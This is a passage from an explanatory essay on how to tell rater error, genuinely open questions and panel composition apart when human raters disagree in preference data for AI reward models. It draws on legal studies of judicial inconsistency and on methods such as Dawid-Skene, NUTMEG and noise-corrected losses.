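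The filter can also mislead people who later study the dataset. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether a strong preference among some of HelpSteer3's raters predicted how a remaining rater had voted. At medium and high strengths, the remaining rater agreed every time. This probably follows from the filter. Raters used a scale from −3 to 3, so if two raters preferred A by 2 points, a third who preferred B would be at least 3 points away, and the dataset's creators had already removed every pair with a gap that large. The paper cautions that its result holds only for the raters who remained.

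Removing unusual raters can remove a point of view. Among the three psychiatrists, A's average score was 4.19, while B's and C's were 3.76 and 3.64. A developer who dropped A as an outlier would lose the psychiatrist who put safety first. Some developers select for agreement before the work begins. For *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated images, prospective raters had to match at least 16 of 20 reference choices by professional artists. The researchers then trained only on pairs for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 percent. The entry test is a sensible way to find people who judge as artists do, but their later agreement is weak evidence of how much the public would agree.

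Changing the question format can also raise agreement among the same raters judging the same items. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of images, five raters compared 612 pairs of images directly and also rated each image separately. At least four of the five agreed on 65.6 percent of the direct comparisons, but on only 52.7 percent of the preferences inferred from their ratings.

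HelpSteer3's scale has no option for a tie, and forcing raters to choose can raise or lower agreement. If ten lawyers think two answers are equally good, they will all agree if they can call a tie, but split about 5-5 if they have to guess. If they all break the tie by choosing the longer answer, they will vote unanimously for an answer that none of them thinks is better. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) avoids this problem with a "Hard to Say" option. It also keeps the questions that divided its three annotators, and reports results separately for questions with votes of 3-0, 2-1 and 1-1-1.

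Discussion before voting also raises agreement, whether because raters correct one another's mistakes or because some give way. Jafari and colleagues kept their joint session short partly because they feared that a longer discussion would measure "group conformity". *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports a study in which two groups, made up of seven Korean lawyers in total, judged the same AI answers and were not allowed to communicate with each other. Agreement between groups that have not communicated is better evidence of a shared standard than agreement reached through discussion.

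A practical argument for filtering is that it seems to produce good reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 that chose the right answer on 92.0 percent of RewardBench items, the best result at the time. But every RewardBench item has one answer marked as correct, so the test doesn't measure how a reward model handles questions that divide people. Users will still ask such questions, and a reward model trained on filtered data will have to score the answers after seeing few similar examples in training.

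Zhang and colleagues could study the HelpSteer2 pairs that raters disagreed on only because the dataset's creators later released the individual scores, including those for the samples they had dropped.

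## Telling error, indeterminacy and panel composition apart

A split vote contains at least one error if the question has one right answer, but may contain none if it doesn't. Votes alone therefore can't show how many errors raters made, only the fewest they could have made if a given share of the questions have no single right answer. The law professor Joshua Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, worked out how to calculate this minimum for judges who decide cases alone.

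He defines three rates. Inconsistency is the chance that two judges picked at random would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law does not require a single result. Error is the share of cases in which the judge's decision conflicts with the result the law requires. Inconsistency depends only on what judges do, but indeterminacy and error depend on what the law requires, which legal philosophers dispute. A researcher can use the method without entering that dispute, because it doesn't require saying which cases are indeterminate or which decisions are wrong.

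A court can be consistent and still decide cases badly. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who agree perfectly because they both get every case wrong. Adding a third judge who gets every case right makes the court less consistent but lowers its average error rate.

### How often two judges would disagree

In many courts each case goes to a single judge, so nobody sees how another judge would have decided it. But if the court assigns cases at random, researchers can compare how often each judge rules for one side. Suppose two judges each rule for the plaintiff in half of their cases. Their rates would be equal whether they would agree on every case, disagree on every case, or decide at random.

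Unequal rates are more informative. If one judge rules for the plaintiff in a share r of cases and the other in a share s, then

|r − s| ≤ share of cases on which they disagree ≤ the smaller of r + s and 2 − r − s.

Two judges disagree least if the stricter one rules only for plaintiffs whom the more lenient one would also favor, and most if they favor as few of the same plaintiffs as possible.

We can check this formula against votes on the US Supreme Court, because all the justices normally vote on the same cases. In the terms from 2000 to 2009, Justice Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal side in 29 percent of cases and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 62 percent. Those rates alone would allow them to disagree in anywhere from 33 to 91 percent of cases. They actually disagreed in 41 percent, which is above the minimum because in 4 percent of cases Thomas took the liberal side and Ginsburg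 the conservative one.

Developers can use the same formula even if each preference pair gets only one vote, as long as they record who cast it and assign the pairs at random. For example, a rater who picks the longer answer 45 percent of the time and one who picks it 75 percent of the time would disagree on at least 30 percent of pairs if they saw the same ones. Counting how often each rater picks "answer A" would not help, because the order of the answers is usually arbitrary and every rater's rate would be close to 50 percent. Developers therefore have to guess which feature divides the raters. Two raters who care equally about length but disagree about accuracy could pick the longer answer equally often.

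### The least possible error

Fischman illustrates the next step with an imaginary court of seven judges who rule for the plaintiff in 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 percent of cases. Each case is equally likely to go to any of them.

Let a be the share of cases in which the law requires a ruling for the plaintiff, and u the share it leaves open. A judge who never errs rules for the plaintiff in all of the first group and may do so in any of the second, so that judge's rate of ruling for the plaintiff is between a and a + u. A judge whose rate is below a must have wrongly ruled against some plaintiffs, and a judge whose rate is above a + u must have wrongly ruled for some. In both cases, the share of the judge's decisions that are wrong is at least the distance between the judge's rate and the range.

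Because a is unknown, the method is to choose a value of u, try every possible value of a, and keep the one that gives the lowest average error.

If u = 0, every case has a right answer and the range shrinks to a single number. The average distance from that number is lowest when it is the median rate, 30 percent. The seven judges' rates are then 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30 points away, an average of 12.9 points, so at least 12.9 percent of the court's decisions must be wrong.

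If the law leaves 20 percent of cases open, a range such as 20 to 40 percent gives the lowest average miss. Four judges fall inside it, and the other three miss it by 10, 10 and 20 points, an average of 5.7 points across all seven. If the law leaves half of the cases open, a range from 10 to 60 percent includes every judge.

| Cases the law leaves open | Decisions that must be wrong |
|---|---|
| None | At least 12.9% |
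| 20% | At least 5.7% |
| 50% | Possibly none |

Therefore, if these judges never err, at least half of their cases have no right answer. If every case has a right answer, as a follower of Dworkin might believe, the judges get at least one in eight wrong. The calculation doesn't favor either assumption, but it rules out the view that nearly every case has a right answer and the judges nearly always find it.

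The true error rate could be much higher than the minimum. The median judge might rule for the right number of plaintiffs but often for the wrong ones, or the law might require a plaintiff win rate far from 30 percent.

### Asylum claims in New York

Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in the New York Immigration Court in 2003. Asylum applicants in the United States have to show a well-founded fear of persecution at home. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge should have had a similar mix of strong and weak claims. One judge granted asylum in 2 percent of cases and another in 89 percent, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between them.

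Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on between 27 and 52 percent of these claims. At least 20 percent of the decisions were wrong if every claim had a right answer, and at least 10 percent were wrong if a fifth of the claims were open. The judges could have avoided error only if at least 84 percent of the claims were open.

These figures come from a working draft. Fischman warned in it that he had not yet corrected a problem with his use of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. He suspected that the results would not change much, and a rough check supports him. If the rates of the 27 judges who decided at least 50 cases were spaced evenly from 2 to 89 percent, their average distance from the median would be about 23 points, close to his minimum error of 20 percent. The gap between the two extreme judges is 87 points, close to his figure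 of 84.

A "wrong" decision in these data need not involve a mistake about the law. Judges also had to decide whether they believed the applicants, and some were far more skeptical than others. The analysis also counts a claim as refused if the applicant withdrew it or failed to appear. This is reasonable because applicants gave up more often when they drew a strict judge, and leaving out their claims would make strict judges look more lenient. But some of the errors may therefore be in claims on which the judge never ruled.

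Asylum outcomes still varied significantly from judge to judge after 2003. *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, by TRAC, a research center that collects US government records, found this variation in 223,469 decisions by 492 judges in fiscal years 2016 to 2021.

In 2021 Fischman extended the approach to appeals by assuming that reasonable judges should not disagree in easy cases, a premise that people on both sides of the philosophical dispute can accept. The calculation then shows which combinations of hard cases and clear errors could explain the judges' disagreement. Getting a hard case wrong doesn't count as a clear error, so Dworkin could accept that a large share of cases are hard and still believe they have right answers. Judges in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, disagreed so widely over asylum appeals that many cases must have been hard, many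 decisions must have been clear errors, or both. In the D.C. Circuit, by contrast, votes on labor and environmental cases were consistent with 90 percent of cases being easy and 1 percent of decisions being clear errors. That fits the common estimate among judges that about one case in ten is hard, but the votes are equally consistent with a larger share of hard cases.

### Judges who are equally strict

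Comparing rates misses any disagreement between judges who are equally strict. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, found a way to detect some of it in Canadian refugee appeals, which have two rounds with different judges, so the second judge's decision can be used to check the first's.

Suppose two first-round judges, A and B, each get 100 similar claims and let 20 through. In the second round, 12 of the claims A let through succeed, but only 6 of B's do. If the second-round judges treat all claims alike, A and B can't have been choosing the same kinds of claim. Had both seen the same 100 claims, A would have let through at least 6 promising claims that B stopped. Since both let 20 through, B must also have let through at least 6 that A stopped. They would disagree on at least 12 of the 100 claims, even though their equal pass rates are consistent with no disagreement.

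Norris estimated that judges with the same approval rate disagreed on 13 percent of claimants. In later work he calculated that judges disagree on at least 17 percent of all appeals, two and a half times the figure from older methods. That is high, because two judges who each approve 14 percent of appeals, the average rate, can disagree on at most 28 percent.

### One hundred preference pairs

A developer who shows the same pairs to several raters can observe disagreement on each pair instead of inferring it from rates. Suppose five raters judge 100 pairs and are unanimous on 60, split 4–1 on 25, and split 3–2 on 15. Two of these raters drawn at random would disagree on 19 percent of the pairs, on average.

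If every pair has a right answer, at least 55 of the 500 votes are errors. The count is 55 when the majority is always right, with one error on each 4–1 pair and two on each 3–2 pair.

| Pairs with no right answer | Fewest possible errors | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 11% |
| The fifteen 3–2 pairs | 25 | 5% |
| All forty split pairs | 0 | 0% |

The open questions need not be the ones with the closest votes. Raters may split 3–2 over a difficult calculation that has an answer, and 4–1 over a matter of taste. If the open pairs were fifteen of the 4–1 pairs instead, the minimum would be 8 percent. Some of the unanimous pairs may be open too.

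The majority may also be wrong. If the lone dissenter was right on five of the 4–1 pairs, each of those pairs has four errors instead of one, and the total rises from 55 to 70, or 14 percent of votes. At worst, the minority is right on every split pair and all five raters are wrong on every unanimous pair, which makes 89 percent of votes errors.

A developer could rule out that possibility by assuming that raters who nearly all agree must be right. Fischman discusses a similar assumption about judges, and some legal positivists would accept it because they think law depends on what officials accept. The assumption is much less safe in medicine, where every doctor on a panel may have learned the same outdated treatment.

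These figures don't show what five other raters would have chosen or how many of the 55 minority votes were mistakes. To find out either, the developer has to collect something other than more votes of the same kind.

### Asking the same rater twice

The simplest experiment is to show raters a pair again after they have had time to forget it. In the emoji example, rater error, an open question and two schools of thought could each explain the seven votes for A and three for B, but they imply different results for a second vote.

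If each lawyer has an independent 30 percent chance of error each time, 42 percent will change their answer when asked again. If the question is open, and six lawyers in ten pick at random while the other four always choose the longer answer, 30 percent will change. If the lawyers belong to two schools with settled views, nobody will. A low rate of change would therefore count against random error as the main cause, but a high rate would be less helpful for telling error from an open question, because 42 and 30 percent are fairly close.

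People change their answers even about very simple material. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found people in PRISM, a dataset of human scores for AI replies, who had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

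The researchers sorted 44 cases in which the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, as with the greeting. Another 14 seemed to involve opinions formed on the spot. For example, one person gave a score of 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive. Four looked like confusion or carelessness, as when someone gave scores of 1 and 47 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The last case seemed to involve a real but unsettled opinion.

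Sorting unstable votes by cause is useful because the causes call for different treatment. The 47 was probably an error. The scores for the greeting probably were not, since there is no obvious reason why 50 would be right and 100 wrong. But the researchers had to infer each cause mostly from the content of the exchange, and a person's score for a greeting might also depend on which other replies they had just seen. Since all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, the shares do not show how common these causes are among ratings in general.

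A variation is to reword the question. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system would be, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent, and 17 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points within a pair. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technical request for much the same thing. If equally dangerous requests deserve the same score, at least one of those ratings is badly wrong. The person may not have understood the technical version.

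Repeating the question can't reveal mistakes that a rater makes every time. A doctor who has learned the wrong dose will give the same wrong answer again. Repetition also can't reveal that raters are using different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own reading consistently.

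### Letting raters explain themselves

If a minority vote comes from a misread fact, a short conversation may be enough to correct it. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed their disagreements and classified some as errors and others as "orthogonal", meaning they accepted that all the differing answers were correct. Before the review, they had given exactly the same answer for 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72 percent for every question.

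Most of the remaining disagreements were "subjective", meaning that the annotators still disagreed but thought the other person had a valid reading of the comment and the instructions. They rejected the other reading altogether in at most 9 percent of disagreements. These judgments are informative, but colleagues may find it easier to call a disagreement subjective than to tell someone they are wrong.

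Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence that a question has a correct answer. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) reports that raters reached full agreement on a question that the law had not settled. Two attorneys judged whether paragraphs in US government documents fell under a legal privilege that protects officials' internal deliberations. They disagreed on 75 of 447 paragraphs, and in 69 of those the same attorney judged that the privilege applied.

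When the attorneys compared notes, they found that many of the disputed paragraphs came from "talking points", which prepare an official to announce a policy in public. Courts had no settled view on whether the privilege covers such documents, but the attorneys still agreed on a final label for every paragraph. Their labels are consistent and may be sensible, but a developer who saw only the final version would not know that many of them rest on an open legal question.

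A developer can learn more from a discussion by recording each rater's private vote before and after it, along with the reason for any change. "I missed the line about the patient's kidney disease" is good evidence of an error, because someone can check for the line. "I see your point" doesn't explain why the rater changed their vote. The developer can also have a second group discuss the same pairs separately. If one group unanimously chooses A and the other unanimously chooses B, at least one discussion did not lead its group to a right answer.

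### Asking somebody more expert

If raters disagree because they lack knowledge, they should disagree less as they become more expert. Norris later found some evidence of this kind in refugee appeals. He combined the disagreements into a measure of each judge's quality, and found that it rises with experience and falls with workload. Workload doesn't change what the law requires, so this suggests that some of the disagreement is error.

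Medical researchers often ask a senior colleague to settle disagreements between annotators. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and a senior hematologist settled the cases where they disagreed. The hematologist also classified each disagreement as a slip that would not affect treatment, a difference in conclusions that would lead to different treatment, or a difference in detail between two correct answers.

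Those categories are more useful to a developer than the final answer alone. For example, two raters can disagree without either being wrong if they answer at different levels of detail, and the remedy is to ask a more precise question. But the hematologist saw both annotators' answers side by side, which may have made it harder to think of an answer that neither had given. The result is also still one senior person's opinion. A developer could send some pairs to two senior experts who work separately. If they split as often as the junior raters did, seniority has not removed the cause of the disagreement.

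It can also be hard to tell expertise from authority. For *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024), two senior political scientists labeled the arguments in an essay by the influential international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz. In one part of the task they disagreed 159 times, a quarter of the total. They resolved all their disagreements without a third expert. In another part, where one of them had often overlooked a link between two statements, they mostly adopted the view of the person who had used the labeling scheme for longer. That person's experience probably did help them notice more, but the same pattern would appear if the other had deferred to them on questions with no right answer.

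Experts who trained together may agree because they learned the same convention rather than because their answer is correct. A highly qualified panel may also stay divided. The experts in MultiPref disagreed on about half of all pairs when ties counted as a separate choice. Persistent disagreement among experts is less likely to come from carelessness, but it is equally consistent with there being no single right answer and with the right answer being hard to find.

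### Clarifying the rule

When raters disagree because the instructions are vague, better instructions should make them agree more. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 trial items to find gaps in a guideline, revised it, and had five people label each item independently. All five chose different labels for only about 1 percent of items. The paper concludes that the remaining disagreements come from real borderline cases, not unclear instructions.

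That conclusion may be correct, but the 1 percent figure is poor evidence for it. If five people chose at random among five labels, they would all choose different ones only 3.8 percent of the time. An unclear instruction usually has two plausible readings, so it would tend to produce 3–2 splits, which this figure doesn't count.

A better test is to give the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one with the old guideline and one with the new. If 15 percent of pairs split 3–2 under the old guideline and 4 percent under the new one, the old wording caused most of the close votes. Random assignment to separate groups matters because raters who see the same pairs a second time may agree more for other reasons, such as practice.

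Even if raters agree much more under the new guideline, the old votes may not have been errors, because the new wording may have settled a question the designers had never considered. If raters still disagree, some may not have read the guideline or may have misunderstood it, and it may still have gaps.

### Changing the pool of raters

A developer can test whether the result depends on who is asked by showing the same pairs to a panel recruited elsewhere. Two panels from the same pool will also sometimes reach different majorities by chance, so the developer needs to measure how often that happens. Suppose two panels of five Toronto lawyers choose different winners on 8 pairs in 100, while a Toronto panel and a Calgary panel choose different winners on 20. Only the difference of 12 is evidence that the city matters.

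Developers sometimes change the pool without meaning to when they remove raters who seem unreliable. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters had, on average, scored requests about 13 points higher for harm.

The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data toward permissiveness, but there is at least one other explanation. On a scale with a fixed top, people who score near the top have less room to vary. Someone who scores every request 100, for example, is perfectly consistent and also rates everything as extremely harmful. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove careless people or people who find fewer things harmful, and the 18.6 percent figure would be the same in either case.

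If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, a statistical model can help to separate carelessness from differences between groups. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, assume that each group has its own true label for every item. A rater either gives the group's label or ignores it and answers out of habit, for example by always clicking "yes". If θ is the chance that a rater answers properly, and g is the chance that a careless answer happens to match, then

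P(the vote matches the group's label) = θ + (1 − θ)g.

A rater who answers properly 80 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin will match the group's label 90 percent of the time. The program searches for the group labels and the reliability of each rater that best explain all the votes.

If the same ten contract lawyers, drawn from the two schools, judged many questions about signatures, a method that assumes one true label per question would rate the three who keep voting against the majority as unreliable. NUTMEG, given each lawyer's school, can assign each school its own answer and rate all ten as reliable.

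Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They created 150 raters, put 20 percent of them in a minority group, and gave each of 500 items five votes. As the groups disagreed more often, older methods got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the older method it most resembles.

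The method needs enough votes from each group. When a group made up 30 percent of the raters, five votes per item were enough to recover its labels with 92 percent accuracy, but when it made up 10 percent, even 15 were too few. With five votes per item, about 59 percent of items would get no vote from a group that small. Deliberately recruiting raters from the group would work better than collecting more votes from everybody.

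On real ratings of politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each demographic group's answers better than models trained on majority votes or on every individual vote. On real ratings of offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons unrelated to their demographic group, such as whether they noticed sarcasm or minded swearing.

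NUTMEG cannot tell error from indeterminacy, because it treats each group's shared answer as correct for that group. If every member of one school of lawyers misread the same statute, NUTMEG would record the misreading as that school's correct label. If a question were open and careful raters chose at random, it would tend to treat their votes as careless. It also depends on the developer choosing the right groups, since sorting contract lawyers by age or gender would not reveal a division over what counts as signing.

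### Checking against a known answer

The most direct way to test whether raters make errors is to give them questions with verifiable answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems this way, using 50 unpublished physics research calculations collected from specialists. Each had an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right.

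Even a problem designed to have one verifiable answer can have more than one. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so different answers could be correct. The researchers' grading allows for the conventions that the AI systems chose, but an answer key that accepted only one convention could have marked a correct answer wrong. Developers should therefore check that a question has only one correct answer before they count a vote against the known answer as an error.

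A developer can include some verifiable pairs, such as two answers that give different doses of a common drug or different deadlines for an appeal. Suppose the five raters in the example above each make errors on 5 percent of those. If they erred independently and at the same rate on all pairs, their errors would produce about twenty 4–1 splits in 100 pairs, close to the 25 they actually had. But those errors would produce only about two 3–2 splits, and the raters had 15, so most of the 3–2 splits would need another explanation.

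Rater error might still explain the disagreement, because the pairs without a known answer may be harder. Developers can look up a drug dose but not the best way to tell a frightened patient about a rare cancer, and raters who are excellent at judging doses may be poor at judging how to break the news. Verifiable questions are also the most likely to have right answers, so good results on them are little help in estimating how many of the other questions have none.

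Even partial checks can narrow the range. Suppose that on 14 of the 25 pairs with a 4–1 vote, the lone dissenter misread the prompt and the majority was right. On five of the 15 pairs with a 3–2 vote, checking the medical or legal facts settles the matter, three times in favor of the majority and twice in favor of the minority. The confirmed errors are then 14 + (3 × 2) + (2 × 3) = 26, or 5.2 percent of all 500 votes, whether or not every pair has a right answer. If every remaining pair also has a right answer, there are at least 57 errors, or 11.4 percent, slightly above the earlier minimum because the majority was wrong twice. The developer still can't tell a mistake from an open question on the other 21 split pairs.

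## Reward models that infer one answer and reward models that predict a spread

A developer has to train a reward model even if nobody can explain 21 of the split pairs. Some training methods treat split votes as imperfect evidence of one hidden answer and estimate that answer. Others predict the split itself. Coyne's account of raters' jobs suggests that the first approach fits raters who all aim at one standard, and the second fits raters who represent people with different preferences.

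### Estimating answers and error rates together

The best-known method for recovering hidden answers comes from work on patient records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the true answers. The method starts from a guess at the answers, usually the majority vote, and then repeats two steps until the numbers stop changing:

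1. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their votes with the current guesses.
2. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the votes of accurate raters.

Suppose doctors P, Q and R judge 100 pairs. All three agree on 49. R disagrees with the other two on 33, P on 9 and Q on 9. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that A and B are equally likely to be right and that each doctor is as accurate when A is right as when B is.

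P and Q are in the majority on 91 pairs and R on 67, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 91, 91 and 67 percent. Now take a pair on which Q and R chose A and P chose B. The odds that A is right are

(0.91 / 0.09) × (0.67 / 0.33) × (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 2.

The votes of P and Q cancel out because the two are equally accurate, so only R's vote counts and the probability of A is just 67 percent. When R is the one who disagrees, the majority is right with a probability of 98 percent. With these new probabilities, the accuracy estimates for P, Q and R become 90, 90 and 61 percent, and further rounds settle at 90, 90 and 60. A vote from P then multiplies the odds of an answer by 9 and a vote from R by only 1.5, so one doctor like P outweighs five like R.

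The same 100 pairs would fit equally well if P and Q were right 10 percent of the time and R 40 percent. Starting from the majority vote steers the method away from that solution, but this assumes that most raters are usually right. An outside check on the raters is better than relying on that assumption. *VGGSounder* (2025), an audio-visual test for AI systems, fixed the answers to a trusted set of items in advance and used them to estimate how reliable each annotator was.

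The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of answer, so it can allow for a rater who calls too many pairs a tie. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which also estimates how difficult each item is. In GLAD, the chance that a rater finds the true label is σ(ability × ease). If ease is zero, even the best rater can only guess. Ratings of a question with no correct answer would look the same, but GLAD would still assume that the question has one.

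Dawid-Skene works well if votes come from one hidden answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated votes about items whose true labels were known, and Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the labels than majority voting did. However, every item in the simulation had a true label, and many preference pairs may not have one.

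*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with a tie as a third possible hidden answer. The method labeled 29 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent under simple vote counting. The researchers dropped the ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. But when raters are equally reliable, the formula gives a unanimous pair only about 1.7 times the weight of a pair on which they split 3–2.

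A Llama model trained this way on MultiPref won 46.6 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, up from 43.7 percent with ordinary training. Just dropping the pairs that raters felt least confident about gave 45.2 percent, so perhaps half of the gain comes from removing unclear pairs. The HelpSteer2 results are harder to interpret because that dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of votes as one person, so a reliability score for "position three" may describe many people.

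### Correcting the loss for flipped votes

A developer who suspects random slips can also keep every vote and change the loss. Suppose each vote has a chance ε of going to the wrong answer by accident. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the chance of seeing a vote for A as

(1 − ε)σ(d) + ε(1 − σ(d)),

where d is again the score of A minus the score of B. The loss is minus the logarithm of this quantity. If a share p of the recorded votes favors A, the best fit is σ(d) = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε). For the emoji pair, where p = 0.7, the results are:

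| Assumed flip rate | Share for A without flips | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.61 |
| 30% | 100% | No finite limit |

The last row is the error world, where every vote for B was a mistake. The first row fits the two-schools world, where no vote for B was a mistake. The result depends heavily on the flip rate, and the ten votes fit every rate in the table equally well.

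*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another correction, which subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped votes:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss if A won − ε × loss if B won] / (1 − 2ε).

It gives the same score gaps as the table. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because votes that are wrong half the time contain no information. According to the guide, flip rates between 5 and 20 percent cover most real annotation noise. Two raters who each flip 20 percent of their votes would disagree on 32 percent of pairs, so a developer who accepts that range could attribute much ordinary disagreement to accidents.

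Some losses don't require the developer to know the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) considers losses for which the penalties for a vote and its opposite add up to a constant. Random flips then shrink the differences in loss between reward models but don't change which one has the lowest loss, as long as fewer than half of the votes flip. But such a loss is lowest when the majority's answer leads by as much as possible, whether it won 51 percent of the votes or 99, so it can't preserve a 70–30 split.

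Mistakes are more likely on some pairs than on others, so Xu and colleagues estimate a flip rate for each pair from features such as the lengths of the two answers and the difference between them. A pair with an estimated rate of 50 percent has no effect on training, and above that the method can train the system toward the answer the rater rejected. This seems risky for preference data because length is one of the most common things raters disagree about. The method could treat a preference for short answers as rater error.

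These estimates can be rough. *PLC-DPO* (2026) deliberately flipped 20 percent of the labels in a dataset and then estimated the chance that each label was wrong. The average estimate was 47 percent for the flipped labels and 20 percent for the untouched ones. Some of the untouched labels may really have been wrong, and others may have been matters of opinion.

Purely random scatter in labels may not need correction if there is enough data, but consistent disagreement doesn't average out in the same way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found a scaling trend with clean labels that persisted in an experiment where about a third of 300,000 labels differed from what a noiseless rater would have chosen. The paper's theory predicts that training on noisy labels needs more comparisons before the trend appears.

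### A careful minority that looks careless

Suppose the ten contract lawyers judge 100 pairs. They all agree on 80. The other 20 concern signatures, and on those the seven lawyers of one school always outvote the three of the other. Dawid-Skene would estimate that the seven are right every time and that the three are right on 80 percent of pairs. Even if a developer capped the seven lawyers' estimated accuracy at 99 percent, the odds in favor of the larger school's answer on each signature pair would be more than a trillion to one.

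So the method turns a 70–30 split into near certainty. It also gives the three lawyers' votes less weight on every other subject. If one of them later spots a missed filing deadline that the others overlooked, that lawyer's vote counts for less because of an unrelated dispute about signatures.

In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, older methods including Dawid-Skene lost the minority's answers. The researchers warn that developers who rely on such methods could mistake good annotators for bad ones.

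Something similar may be happening with real preference data. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of MultiPref's raters while training an AI system, and lowers the score of raters whose votes conflict with the system's learned preferences. The paper calls these raters noisy, and they may be, but a careful rater with unusual standards would also get a low score. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) also learns scores and rater competence together. Its competence model belongs to a family in which a rater chooses A with probability σ(cd), where c is higher for more competent raters. A rater who tosses a coin has c = 0. One who consistently applies the opposite standard would fit best with a negative c, as would a rater trying to sabotage the data.

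Filters meant to remove careless raters can have the same effect. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested filters on simulated careless raters, and most of the filters were far better at catching raters who click at random than raters who always give the same answer. On subjective questions, careless raters' answers are often more regular than careful raters' answers, so a filter that looks for unusual votes may remove sincere minority opinions instead.

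A developer can look for signs that raters were careful without relying on whether they agreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on which raters disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive. The raters also marked the words that justified their choice. In 58 percent of the pairs who chose different labels, both raters marked more than half of the words that either had marked. This suggests that they saw the same evidence but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful. But the posts may have contained only a few offensive words, so even a hurried rater could have marked the same ones.

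Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each rater's votes by how consistent the rater is. In the two-schools world, the three lawyers would keep full weight, but so would a lawyer who repeatedly makes the same mistake.

### Soft labels and ties

Soft labels are the simplest way to record a split among raters. They too contain sampling error, because a developer has only a few votes from which to estimate the share in a wider population. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the estimate as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the share and m is the number of votes. For seven votes out of ten, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so the true share among contract lawyers could easily be 55 or 85 percent. With four votes per pair, as in MultiPref, the standard error would be 23 points.

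A developer can check how well a reward model predicts splits by comparing the predicted and observed shares on new pairs. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes research competitions that do this by adding up the differences. If the prediction is 60–40 and the vote is 70–30, the total difference is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. On a test that counts only correct winners, that prediction and a prediction of 99–1 would both get full marks.

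Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a soft label can express disagreement only by bringing two scores closer together. A 50–50 vote makes the two scores equal whether the replies differ only by a comma or half the raters find the first dangerous and the other half find the second useless.

A tie button separates these cases. The usual way to add ties to the Bradley-Terry rule is to assume that a rater names a winner only if the difference they perceive is larger than a threshold t:

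P(A preferred) = σ(d − t)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − t)

P(tie) = the remainder.

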